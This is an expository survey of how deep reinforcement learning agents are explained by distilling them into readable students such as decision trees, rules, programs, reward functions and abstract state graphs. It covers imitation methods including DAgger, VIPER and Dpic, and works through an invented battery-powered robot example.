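# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents by distillation: five families of methods and their unsolved problems

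## What it means to explain an agent by distillation

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program stores what it learns in a neural network. Such systems have beaten professional players at board games and video games, and researchers have tried them on traffic lights, power grids and robots. People can't work out what such a system will do next, or why, by reading the network's weights.

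Distillation explains a trained network through a second model that people can read. A researcher lets the network act, records what it does, and fits the second model to that record. The network is the *agent*, or teacher; papers also call it the oracle or the expert. The readable model is the *student*, or surrogate. It may be a diagram of the situations that the agent treats differently, a decision tree, a list of rules, a short program, or a reward function that would explain the agent's behaviour.

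Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traces the term "distillation" to earlier work on compressing neural networks, where the student was a smaller network that nobody intended to interpret. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) still uses the term this way, describing policy distillation as combining one or more experts into a single network, usually a shallower one.

### States, actions and returns

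The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step t, the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward rₜ, and arrives in a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of what comes next depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

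Training aims at a high *return*, the total reward from some step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The *value* V(s) of a state s is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows its policy. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s, whether or not the policy would choose it, and follows the policy afterwards. The difference between two Q-values in the same state is therefore the expected return lost by taking the worse action once.

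*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts training methods into two classes. Value-based methods, such as deep Q-networks, train a network to estimate Q-values and then choose the action with the highest one, which works only for a small, discrete set of actions. Policy-based methods train a network to output the action itself and can handle continuous quantities such as a steering angle. Many of these add a second network, the critic, to estimate values. A distillation method that needs Q-values can take them directly from a deep Q-network, but not from a policy network without a critic.

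### A robot with a battery

To illustrate the terms, we use an invented robot that moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. Its battery holds 15 units and loses 1 per step. Cell 0 recharges it to full. In cell 5, trying to move right leaves the robot in place and earns a reward of 1 per step. The episode ends if the battery runs out anywhere but in cell 0. A state consists of a cell number and a battery level. The trained agent goes left when the battery is at 5 or below and right otherwise.

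The robot starts at cell 0 with a full battery, moves five cells to cell 5, pushes five times, and turns back with 5 units of charge left. It reaches cell 0 with an empty battery and starts again. The loop takes 15 steps and earns a reward of 5.

With γ = 0.99, going left from cell 5 with 5 units left has a Q-value of about 31.7, because the robot gets home and can repeat the loop indefinitely. Pushing once more has a Q-value of 1, because the robot earns one extra point but turns back a step too late and runs out of charge in cell 1. With 6 units left, the Q-values are about 32.4 for pushing and 31.7 for leaving, so a mistake there loses only about 0.7.

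The loop covers little of the state space. Cells 1 to 5 and battery levels 1 to 15 make 75 combinations, though no policy could reach some of them, such as cell 5 with a full battery. The robot passes through 14 of the 75, plus cell 0 with a full battery. These 15 are its *visited states*.

Anyone can follow the agent's rule as stated above, but the network does not store it in that form. Suppose the network takes the cell number and the battery level as inputs and has two hidden layers of 64 units and one output for each action. It then has 4,482 weights and biases, and no single one of them represents the threshold at 5. Qing and colleagues describe the same problem in networks of realistic size. Nobody can trace the effect of every parameter and combine the results, so nobody knows which features the network extracts from its input or how it processes them. They give the example of a navigation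 system that sends a driver on a strange route. The system may be avoiding a traffic jam, but the driver has little reason to trust it without an explanation.

Reinforcement learning adds further difficulties. An action often makes sense only given what happens later. For example, the robot's retreat at 5 units makes sense only if we know how long the walk home is. The agent may also contain several networks that depend on one another. If it cannot observe the full state, it needs memory. Without a battery gauge, the robot would have to count its steps since the last recharge. It would keep this count in the internal activations of a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back in at every step.

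### Explaining afterwards, or training something readable

Training a readable policy from the start avoids the problem. Conservative Q-Improvement, a method that Vouros reviews, grows a decision tree during learning. It starts from a single leaf and splits a leaf only when doing so is expected to add enough return. Another method, CUSTARD, gives the agent extra actions that build a tree, so that learning to act and learning to represent the policy as a tree become one task. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works whose policies are readable because of their form.

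Researchers call such policies *intrinsically* interpretable and call explanations that come after training *post-hoc*. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes interpretability, a property of a model, from explainability, an operation performed afterwards using a proxy. Distillation for explanation is post-hoc, and the student is the proxy. In a mixed case, the student learns while the agent is still learning. Vouros warns that the student must then imitate a policy that keeps changing, though it may help explain how the agent learns.

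The student models in this report are meant to cover the agent's behaviour as a whole, unlike some other post-hoc methods. Saliency maps colour the parts of an image that most affected a decision, and behaviour summaries pick out revealing clips of the agent, but neither produces a model that could run in the agent's place. LIME does fit a small linear model, but only around a single input.

The main argument against distillation is that it explains the student, an approximation, rather than the original policy. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, though they grant that students can reach reasonable fidelity and performance. They make the same point about recurrent networks that researchers have converted into small state machines, where the agent acts as if it followed the machine but doesn't work that way internally.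 Vouros adds a conjecture by Rudin and colleagues that opaque models are mostly unnecessary, because a well-designed readable model will usually be about as accurate.

Neural networks are much easier to train than ordinary decision trees, which are not differentiable and so cannot be trained directly with the gradient methods behind deep learning. One workaround is to train a "soft" tree, which makes gradual decisions, and then harden it, but Milani and colleagues note that hardening reduces performance. Distillation also works on an agent that already exists, so people can use it to inspect somebody else's system.

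The strength of the objection depends on which model chooses the agent's actions after distillation. If the student replaces the network, the gap between the two hardly matters, because people read the same model that acts. But if the network still chooses the actions and the student only explains them, every disagreement between the two is an error in the explanation.

### Fidelity, performance, interpretability, verifiability

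*Fidelity* is how closely the student's outputs match the agent's on a stated set of states, and it depends heavily on that set. For example, a student that sends the robot left whenever the battery level is no higher than the cell number agrees with the agent in all 15 visited states, but disagrees in 10 of the 75 combinations of cell and battery level in cells 1 to 5. In cell 1 with 5 units left, for instance, the agent goes home and the student goes on. The two policies suggest different explanations, because the agent's depends only on the battery level while the student's compares it with the distance home, but data from the loop cannot distinguish them.

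*Performance* is the return the student earns when it acts by itself. It can be low even when the student matches the agent in most states. For example, a student that turns back at 4 units instead of 5 matches the agent in 14 of the 15 visited states but strands the robot on its first trip.

*Interpretability* is how well a person can follow the student, either by reading all of it or by working out a single action. The literature has no settled definition. Qing and colleagues quote one based on whether people can understand a decision and another based on whether they can consistently predict it, and tests of the two can disagree. Interpretability depends as much on the student's inputs as on its form. A tree that tests single pixels of a game screen is no more readable than a network, so some methods first convert the image into a list of objects with coordinates.

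*Verifiability* is whether one can prove a stated property of a model for every state in some region with feasible computation. A useful property to prove about the robot is that it always gets home if its battery level is at least its cell number. The agent's rule makes the proof short. At 5 units or below, the robot heads straight for cell 0 and has enough charge to reach it. Above 5, it goes right until it has exactly 5 units left, and no cell is more than five steps from home. With so few states, one could also check the property by running the network in each. If position and charge were continuous, this would be impossible, and any proof about the network would have to account for the whole function that its 4,482 parameters compute.

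A distilled model can do well on one criterion without doing well on the others. For example, a tree with ten thousand leaves may copy the agent almost perfectly and still be too large for anyone to understand.

### Five kinds of student

Methods of distillation fall into five families by what comes out of them. They also differ in what they need from the agent.

| Family | Output for the robot | Needed from the agent |
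|---|---|---|
| Graph of abstract states | "Above 5: right" leads to "5 or below: left" in one step out of 10; the way back takes one step out of 5 | Recorded transitions; often values, or the memory state of a recurrent network |
| Decision tree | Battery at 5 or below? Yes: left. No: right | Actions; for some methods Q-values |
| If-then rules | If the battery is at 5 or below, go left; if it is above 5, go right | Actions |
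| Program | Repeat: while battery > 5, go right; while battery ≤ 5, go left | Actions, including in states that the program itself reaches, so usually a simulator |
| Reward function | 1 for each push right in cell 5, and a large penalty for a flat battery away from cell 0 | Whole trajectories; usually a simulator in which to try out candidate rewards |

An *abstract state* is a group of states treated as one because the agent behaves similarly in them. Topin and Veloso's abstracted policy graphs, which Saulières uses as the standard example, connect these groups by the probabilities of moving between them. The method takes as input the policy, a value function and a set of recorded interactions. Other graph methods convert a recurrent network's memory into a Moore machine, a finite state machine whose output depends only on its current state, so they can't be used for agents without memory.

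Trees and rules can be learned from just a list of states and the agent's actions in them, but many tree methods use more information. VIPER uses Q-values to decide which states to weight most heavily, and linear model U-trees, which have a small linear formula at each leaf, predict the Q-values themselves. Some methods also repeatedly query the agent in states that the student reaches, which requires a running agent and a simulator rather than a log of past behavior.

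People have to supply some of the inputs. Neurally Directed Program Search, which looks for a program that imitates the agent, starts from a sketch that fixes the program's general shape. AI-Interpret, which turns demonstrations into logical rules, needs a set of predicates to write the rules with. The readability of the result depends partly on how well people chose the sketch or the predicates.

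Unlike the others, the reward function is not a policy, so getting actions from it means solving the decision process again with the new reward. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The reward recovered from the robot's behaviour leads to the same loop as the true reward, but it includes a penalty for a flat battery that the designers never wrote. The true reward counts only pushes, and the robot avoids a flat battery because it would lose the pushes still to come.

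### Where the families run together

The robot's tree, rules and program all express the same policy in different notation. Any decision tree can be converted into a set of rules, because each path from the root to a leaf is a rule whose conditions are joined by "and". Silva and colleagues, who trained trees directly, also extracted decision lists from them, which are ordered rules where the first match determines the action. AI-Interpret works in the other direction. It finds a logical formula, converts it into a tree and draws the tree as a flowchart. Vouros describes its output as a logical program, while Saulières counts it among the trees.

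Some methods also turn trees into programs. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues fit an oblique tree, in which each test uses a weighted combination of features instead of a single feature, and then translate it into Python. Saulières classifies the result as a program, although all the learning happened in the tree. Two of the surrogate methods in Saulières's survey use genetic algorithms to find a formula that maps the state to a continuous action. Such a formula is close to a program without branches or loops, though Saulières puts formulas and programs in separate categories.

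The distinction between trees and graphs is also unclear. TripleTree, by Bewley and Lawry, grows a tree that splits the state space by the agent's action, its value estimates and how the state changes over time. The leaves are boxes in the state space that serve as abstract states. Milani and colleagues list TripleTree with policies converted to a readable format, while Saulières lists it with methods that cluster states. Topin and Veloso's procedure repeatedly divides groups of states along the features that matter most, which is nearly the same as growing a tree.

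The division into five is still worth keeping because the outputs help answer different questions. A tree or a rule explains one decision at a time. A graph shows what usually follows what, and a program can express a loop directly. Only a reward function helps predict what the agent might do if someone rebuilt the corridor.

### How the published surveys divide the field

No classification is generally accepted. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)* (2023), a literature review by Bekkemoen, covers ten earlier reviews and 189 studies and proposes another taxonomy. Three surveys cover enough of the five families for a comparison.

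| Family | Vouros | Milani and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Policy explanation | Policy-level | Surrogate model (9 works); state clustering |
| Tree | Policy or outcome explanation | Feature importance | Surrogate model (17) |
| Rules | Policy explanation | Feature importance | Surrogate model (2) |
| Program | Policy explanation | Feature importance | Surrogate model (5) |
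| Reward | Objectives or outcome explanation | Learning process and MDP | Human-readable MDP; expected outcomes |

Vouros sorts methods by the problem they solve: explaining the policy as a whole, explaining the agent's objectives, explaining single outcomes, or inspecting the internal models. Across these categories, Vouros also distinguishes distillation from *mimicking*. Distillation methods transform the agent's internal models into readable ones, while mimicking methods record the agent's decisions, rewards and estimated values as it interacts with its environment. Abstracted policy graphs, linear model U-trees, Neurally Directed Program Search and AI-Interpret all count as mimicking. So does a soft decision tree by Coppens and colleagues, although their paper's title contains the word "distilling". Vouros concedes that the literature draws no clear line between the two. The difference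 is small in any case, since the estimated values that a mimicking method may use also come from the agent's networks. In the more common and broader usage, fitting a student to a trained agent's outputs counts as distillation whether or not the method inspects the network's internals.

Milani and colleagues classify explanations by the part of the learning process they explain. The three classes cover the features behind a single action, the training experience or parts of the decision process behind the behaviour, and the policy over the long run. According to Saulières, the 2024 journal version keeps all three. Milani and colleagues put trees and programs in the first class because one can look up which features led to an action. This placement is too narrow, since a program describes the entire policy as well as individual actions. Qing and colleagues raise the same objection, giving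 programs as an example of a method that belongs in two classes.

Saulières classifies methods by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of events or a single action) and how. This comes closest to a division by output, since surrogate models have their own heading, with subheadings by form. Among papers up to 2024, 17 works on surrogates use trees, 9 use graphs, 5 use programs, 2 use rules and 2 use equations. Rules are evidently more popular for policies that researchers trained to be readable from the start than for students, with 12 works using rules for such policies and 10 using trees.

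Reward fits worst, because none of the three surveys treats a recovered reward function as a form of surrogate, and each splits the subject or moves it elsewhere, as the table shows. Qing and colleagues give reward its own class, next to the agent's model, the state and the task. Part of the confusion comes from *reward decomposition*, which all three surveys discuss. It splits a known reward into named parts, such as progress and safety, to show which part favoured an action. As Milani and colleagues note, the designer has to make the split before learning begins, so the technique cannot be applied to a finished agent. Of the two, only inverse reinforcement learning belongs with distillation, because it starts from finished behaviour. Milani and colleagues nonetheless list under decomposition a method by Bica and colleagues that models an expert's reward as preferences over "what if" outcomes.

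## How the student is trained to copy the agent

Most methods that produce trees, rules or programs train the student as a classifier, with states as the inputs and the agent's actions as the labels. They differ in whose runs supply the states and in how much weight they give each disagreement between student and agent. Both choices matter more here than in ordinary classification, because the student's actions affect which states it meets next.

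### Behaviour cloning

The simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, trains the student only on states the agent visits. The researcher runs the agent for some episodes, records its states and actions, and then searches the permitted students, such as all trees with at most 20 leaves, for the one that disagrees with the agent in the fewest recorded states. Any standard learning algorithm can do this search, and a log of the agent's past behaviour provides enough data.

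The trouble starts when the student acts by itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. Suppose that each step of a T-step episode costs between 0 and 1, and that the student picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the agent visits. Then

cost of student ≤ cost of agent + T²ε

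One factor of T comes from the T steps on which the student can make its first mistake. The other comes from the remaining steps, on all of which it may go wrong, because a mistake can take it to a state that the agent never visited and for which it has no data. With T = 100 and ε = 1%, the bound on the extra cost is 100, which is also the maximum total cost of an episode. The bound is tight, since in some problems the extra cost does grow with T².

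Ross and colleagues showed the effect in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A linear controller learned to steer from a shrunken image of the screen by copying a human driver. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning algorithm, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from a distance, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle.

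### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects data where the student goes:

1. Run the agent, record its states and actions, and fit a first student.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up what the agent would do in each of these states and store that action as the label.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data and fit a new student to the whole set.
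5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the student that does best in validation.

In the early rounds the agent may take some of the actions in step 2, so that a poor first student doesn't fill the data with useless states. This helped slightly in Mario, where a full stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 long. The student covered an average distance of 3,030 per stage when the agent's share of the actions halved each round, and 2,980 when the student acted alone from the second round. In the kart game, the student trained with DAgger never fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. A student trained with SMILe, an earlier iterative method, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

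DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of T with a number u:

cost of student ≤ cost of agent + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error of the best available student on the pooled states, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the agent takes over afterwards. If the agent can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u is of order T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

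Distillation suits DAgger well. A human expert tires of labelling thousands of states, while a trained network can label them almost for free.

### When the student cannot represent the agent

Later theory has narrowed DAgger's advantage. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even by querying the expert, so DAgger cannot improve on cloning there. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the student by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert and a student that applies the same rule at every time step, the gap in return then grows only linearly with T, as DAgger's does in favourable cases. Querying the expert does not improve on this without further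 assumptions about the set of students. In their experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, longer episodes did not make the cloned policy worse relative to the expert, once rewards were rescaled for length.

Foster and colleagues mostly assume that the set of permitted students contains the expert, so their results may not make DAgger unnecessary in distillation for explanation. The assumption almost never holds there, because a tree small enough to read can seldom reproduce a large network exactly. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting loss *misspecification error* and separates it from errors due to scarce data or incomplete search. This error depends only on the expert and the set of students, so neither a better algorithm nor more computation can reduce it.

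In the battery robot example, the agent turns back at 5 units of charge. Suppose the student can only test whether the battery is at or below an even number. That leaves a choice between training it to turn back at 4 units and training it to turn back at 6.

| Turns back at | Agreement on the agent's 15 states | What the robot earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the agent) | 15 of 15 | 5 every 15 steps, without end |
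| 4 | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 in total, then a flat battery in cell 1 |
| 6 | 14 of 15 (93%) | 4 every 14 steps, without end |

Each student makes a single mistake, in cell 5, so behaviour cloning does not favour either one. The student that turns back at 4 pushes once too often, and the one that turns back at 6 leaves one push too early.

DAgger doesn't break the tie. On its single trip, the student that turns back at 4 passes through 11 states of the agent's loop and 4 new ones: cell 5 with 4 units, cell 4 with 3, cell 3 with 2 and cell 2 with 1. The agent would go left in all four, and the student already does, so the student agrees with the agent in 14 of the 15 states on its own path as well. From the four new states, the robot can't get home whatever it does. DAgger corrects the mismatch between the states the agent visits and those the student visits, but this student fails because its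 one mistake is so serious.

*SPOT* (2025), which optimises small trees directly, draws a more radical conclusion from the same difficulty. Imitating the network can be counterproductive, because the best readable policy may behave quite differently from the best network. This is a good argument against using distillation to obtain a controller. It is weaker when the purpose is explanation, since a tree optimised without reference to the agent gives no information about the agent.

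### Weighting mistakes by their cost

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted trees small enough to prove things about, and found that DAgger produced much larger ones than necessary. Their explanation was that DAgger ignores the agent's Q-values. Their algorithm Q-DAgger replaces the count of disagreements with the loss

ℓ(s, student) = V(s) − Q(s, student's action)

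where V and Q belong to the agent. This is the return lost by taking the student's action once: about 30.7 if the robot turns back too late, but only 0.7 if it turns back too early. The tie between the two students disappears.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of this loss over the states that the student itself visits equals the difference in return between agent and student. The same holds with discounting, if later losses are discounted too. Starting from the charger with γ = 0.99, the agent's return is 33.3 and that of the student that turns back at 4 is 5.6. The difference of 27.7 is the loss of 30.7 from the student's one mistake, discounted over the ten steps before it.

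The loss is hard to minimise directly because it isn't convex in the student's parameters, so Q-DAgger uses an upper bound on it. Every disagreement in state s costs

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

with the minimum taken over all actions a. In other words, any mistake in a state counts as the worst possible mistake there. States with a large w(s) are the *critical states*, where one wrong action costs much of the future return.

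VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues, adapts Q-DAgger to decision trees. It changes the examples given to CART, the usual algorithm for growing a tree one split at a time, but leaves CART itself unchanged. In each round, VIPER runs the latest student, labels the states it visits with the agent's actions, and adds them to the data from earlier rounds, as DAgger does. It then draws a new training set from this pool, in which each state appears with probability proportional to w(s), and fits the next tree to it. After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that performs best in validation.

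On the robot's loop, the state in which the agent turns back and the four states on the way home have weights between 30.7 and 33.0. The other ten have weights of 2.0 or less, if going left in cell 0 means waiting there for a step. The first five states therefore supply about 91% of the resampled data. The student that turns back at 4 is wrong on about 17% of these data, and the one that turns back at 6 is wrong on about 0.4%. The four hopeless states that DAgger added all have a weight of zero, because no single action there would earn the agent less than its own choice does.

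For agents without Q-values, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability the agent gives each action. This is sound if the agent's probabilities follow its Q-values, as they do when training rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. But an ordinary policy network may be almost certain of its action in a state where the choice matters little, and VIPER would then give that state too much weight.

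### What Q-DAgger guarantees

The bound for Q-DAgger resembles DAgger's without the factor u:

return of agent − return of student ≤ Tε + a term that hardly grows with T

The factor is now part of ε. In DAgger's bound, ε is a rate of disagreement, while here it is an average of weighted disagreements, and the weights can be as large as u. The new bound is better when the student is accurate in the critical states, because its mistakes then have small weights and the bound grows in proportion to T. DAgger's bound stays quadratic in T whenever critical states exist, however well the student does in them. The new guarantee also requires a number of rounds that grows with T² and with the square of the largest weight, which is far more than the 80 rounds that Bastani and colleagues ran on Pong.

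They constructed an example to show how badly agreement can mislead. A row of states runs from −k to k, and each episode starts in the middle. Reaching the right-hand end earns a reward of T − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. A slightly larger reward, T, lies below the second state from the left. The agent goes left and then down to collect T. Suppose only two students are available, "always left" and "always right", and let k be 9, which makes T = 30 in their construction.

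"Always left" takes the agent's action in 9 of the 10 states it passes through, but it earns nothing because its one mistake is to walk past the turning to the prize. "Always right" agrees with the agent in only 1 of its 10 states and earns 30 − α, almost the full amount. A method that counts disagreements would therefore pick "always left". The Q-DAgger loss, averaged over the 30 steps, ranks the two correctly, since it is 1 for "always left" and α/30 for "always right".

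The same example shows that the loss is a limited guide to how well a student explains the agent. The "always right" policy gets nearly as much reward as the agent, but it goes to the opposite end of the row. Anyone who used it to explain the agent's behaviour would be wrong about almost every step.

None of these bounds covers VIPER's trees. DAgger's proof requires a learning algorithm with *no regret*, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed student in hindsight. Such algorithms exist for suitable convex losses, including those of the linear controllers in the kart game. A decision tree's loss isn't convex, because moving a threshold changes the tree's output in jumps. Bastani and colleagues concede that no online algorithm gives trees the required guarantee, so they fit CART to the pooled data as a heuristic. Rule lists and programs are discrete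 in the same way, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them either. The evidence for VIPER is therefore experimental, chiefly that it matched DAgger's scores on Pong with much smaller trees.

### Value-aware training without a simulator

VIPER keeps running the student, so it cannot be used when only a log of the agent's behaviour exists. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) also object, in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, that a half-trained student may reach states the agent would never see, and that these states still influence where the tree splits. The resulting tree can perform well but resemble the agent less.

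Li and colleagues' method, Dpic, uses only the agent's states and penalizes the tree by V(s) − Q(s, a) for the action it chooses. Unlike VIPER's weight, this penalty distinguishes a slightly worse action from a disastrous one. Dpic builds the penalty into the splitting rule. Choosing the split that most reduces the penalty fails when the same action has the lowest penalty on both sides of every possible split, because all splits then score zero. Dpic instead uses an entropy of the penalties, which still distinguishes between splits in that case.

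This objective measures the loss of return exactly only on the states the student visits, but training uses the agent's states as an approximation. The approximation works if the tree is large enough to stay close to the agent. On the pole-balancing task CartPole, where the agent scored 200, trees with at most 3 nodes scored 17.8 with this objective and 175.7 with plain cloning. Li and colleagues therefore add a fixed penalty α for every disagreement, which makes cloning a second term in the objective. With at most 7 nodes, the combined objective reached 194.0, compared with 167.8 for cloning and 181.2 for a version of VIPER restricted to the agent's data.

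Variants of Dpic had the best score in 15 of 18 combinations of task and tree size. This count may overstate Dpic's advantage, because four variants were compared with only three rivals, and Li and colleagues chose α based on the returns it produced. In a commercial fighting game and a driving simulator, the gains over cloning were smaller than the spread between episodes.

The Pong experiment is more directly relevant to explanation. With trees of limited size, Dpic performed about as well as VIPER, and the distribution of its states was much closer to the agent's (a distance of 0.087, compared with 0.345 for VIPER). VIPER without the student's data was as close to the agent as Dpic, but scored −7.6 instead of 21. On Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm has to swing upwards, nearly all the cloned and Dpic trees scored higher than the agent, which scored −102. A higher score is useful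 in a controller, but it also means that the trees behave differently from the agent they are supposed to explain.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* arrives at a similar two-part objective from a theorem about policy improvement. The student's return is at least the agent's return, plus the expected advantage of the student's actions in the agent's states (Q minus V, so usually negative), minus a penalty for the distance between the policies:

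γ / (2(1 − γ)³) × (largest difference between the policies)²

At γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 495,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when the largest difference is below about 0.014. A small, readable student will rarely match the agent that closely. The training algorithm, EXPLAIN, keeps the two terms but replaces the large factor with a weight set by hand (0.01 or 0.001 in the control experiments). The theorem therefore motivates the objective but does not guarantee the result.

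The student in EXPLAIN is a set of linear formulas, one for each action, and training needs one batch of trajectories with the Q-values of all actions. The first test was a pendulum with 100 numbered actions, many of which applied the same force. Cloning penalises the student for choosing a different action from the agent's even when both apply the same force, while the advantage term does not. With only 3 to 10 recorded trajectories, adding that term raised the average return and reduced its variation over six training runs. Cloning alone was enough in a mountain-car task with 50 actions, where small errors do little harm.

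EXPLAIN's third test used an agent that traded a financial instrument. The agent consisted of boosted decision trees rather than a neural network, but it was just as hard to read. The linear student reduced the agent's strategy to a rule that compares the volumes of the best-priced buy and sell orders. The rule buys when the buy volume is larger and bets on a fall in price when the sell volume is larger. It was profitable in a simulation without transaction costs.

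Q-values can also indicate where a student needs more detail. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) divide the state space into regions and fit a linear policy in each by ordinary cloning. They then use the agent's critic to evaluate the student's actions and add regions where the values are lowest. On a lunar-landing task, the student used 56 linear policies on average and achieved a return of 154.8, compared with 161.8 for the agent. When they placed new regions at random instead, the student used 152 policies and achieved 160.8. On a two-legged walker, a student with 117 linear policies achieved a return of only 226, compared with the agent's 313.

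The selection rule of Deproost and colleagues ranks states by Q alone, so it can flag a state as a problem because the agent's own prospects there are poor, even if the student does exactly what the agent would do. The Q-DAgger loss avoids this weakness by using V − Q.

### Rewarding fidelity directly

In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) object to the emphasis on return because they consider every disagreement between student and agent a failed explanation, regardless of its effect on return. Their method, FIPE, scores a student by its return minus η times the squared difference between the probabilities that agent and student give to an action, where η sets the importance of fidelity. Computing this score exactly is impractical, so after each round of data collection FIPE compares a student fitted to the new data with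 the existing one and keeps whichever scores higher. It also keeps a ranked library of at most ten students and drops the worst.

Liu and colleagues tested FIPE on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, including three marines against three and eight against eight. They trained each student ten times and played 20 games after each run. Agreement is the share of decisions in which the student and the agent chose the same action.

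| Student | Wins, 3 marines | Agreement, 3 marines | Wins, 8 marines | Agreement, 8 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, DAgger | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| Tree, VIPER | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| Tree, FIPE | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| Nearest neighbours, FIPE | 94.4% | 92.3% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Support vector machine, FIPE | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

In the smaller battle, FIPE's tree agreed with the agent far more often than VIPER's and also won more games. In the larger battle, VIPER's tree and FIPE's support vector machine agreed with the agent almost equally often, but VIPER's tree won hardly any games, while FIPE's support vector machine won nearly four in five. The problem illustrated by the robot's 93% is therefore not limited to a toy example.

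Liu and colleagues attribute VIPER's collapse to its resampling. When most states have similar weights, resampling discards many examples without singling out the important ones, and this affects rare situations most. A tree learner that accepts weighted examples would not have to discard any, so the criticism applies more to the resampling than to the weights themselves. FIPE's tree did not solve the larger battle either. The students that did better were a support vector machine, which separates actions by weighted sums over many features, and a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up similar recorded states. Both are harder to read as a whole than a small tree.

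## Summarising behaviour as a graph of abstract states

A tree or a program that copies the agent gives its action in each state, but someone has to run it to find out where those actions lead. In a graph of abstract states, each node is a group of states, and each arrow shows how likely the agent's next step is to take it from one group to another. These probabilities depend on the environment as well as on the agent.

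### Abstract policy graphs

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the standard version, the abstract policy graph. Of its three inputs, the policy must always take the same action in the same state, and the value function V(s) can be an estimate. The recorded transitions can be left over from training, because the algorithm discards those in which the finished policy would act differently. It also needs yes-or-no features of the states, though the network itself can use other inputs. The steps are:

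1. Put the recorded states into one group for each action.
2. In each group, calculate how much each feature matters to the value.
3. Find the highest importance in any group, and split that group by that feature.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every importance is below a threshold ε.
5. For each group, count what share of its transitions ends in each group, and write these shares on the arrows.

The importance of a feature f in a group is the size, ignoring the sign, of

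(average V where f is 0 − average V where f is 1) × √(p₀p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states in which f is 0 and 1. A feature therefore scores highly if states with and without it differ in value and both kinds are common. In the worst case, the running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions and to the square of the number of features.

Ideally, two states would share a group only if the agent went on to behave the same way from both. Checking this would mean working out every possible future, so Topin and Veloso instead use the value, which condenses the future into one number. But states with similar values can have different futures. This happens with the battery robot when the only features are "in cell 5" and "battery at 5 or below". Step 1 puts the ten states in which the robot goes right into one group and the five in which it goes left into another.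 Half of the right-going states belong to the walk out and half to the pushing in cell 5. Value rises during the walk and falls with each push, so the two halves have almost the same average, 34.0 and 33.7. The importance of "in cell 5" is therefore 0.14 in this group, and it is 0.32 in the left-going one. Topin and Veloso suggest setting ε to the smallest gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, which is 0.33 for the robot. Both importances are below this, so the algorithm stops at two groups and never separates walking from pushing.

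The splits also help explain single decisions. If a state's group came from splits on three features, changing any of the three would move the state to another group, while changing other features would not. Topin and Veloso tested this on an invented manufacturing task in which the agent makes a product from other items, usually using them up. Each state records which items the agent holds. With 15 items, graphs built from a tenth of the unfinished states classified features as important or unimportant with over 93% accuracy, which rose to 98.7% with 80% of the states.

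Topin and Veloso then increased the number of items, which raised the number of states from 32 to 1,073,741,824. The number of states doubled with every item, while the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. They conclude that the size of the graph depends more on how many actions the task takes than on how many states it has. The design of the tasks helped keep the graphs small, since they generated each task to take about 2m actions on average. They supplied half as many transitions as there were unfinished states, so the amount of data grew with the number of states, to about 268 million transitions for the largest task. The policies came from value iteration, an exact method for small problems, so the experiment did not test whether a neural network's policy would give an equally small graph.

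### What the Markov assumption costs

The robot's graph has two nodes and four arrows:

| Current group | Next step goes right | Next step goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Right-going (10 states) | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| Left-going (5 states) | 1/5 | 4/5 |

To predict several steps ahead, Topin and Veloso assume that the next group depends only on the current group. This Markov property holds for the robot's full states but not for its groups, because grouping discards the exact battery level.

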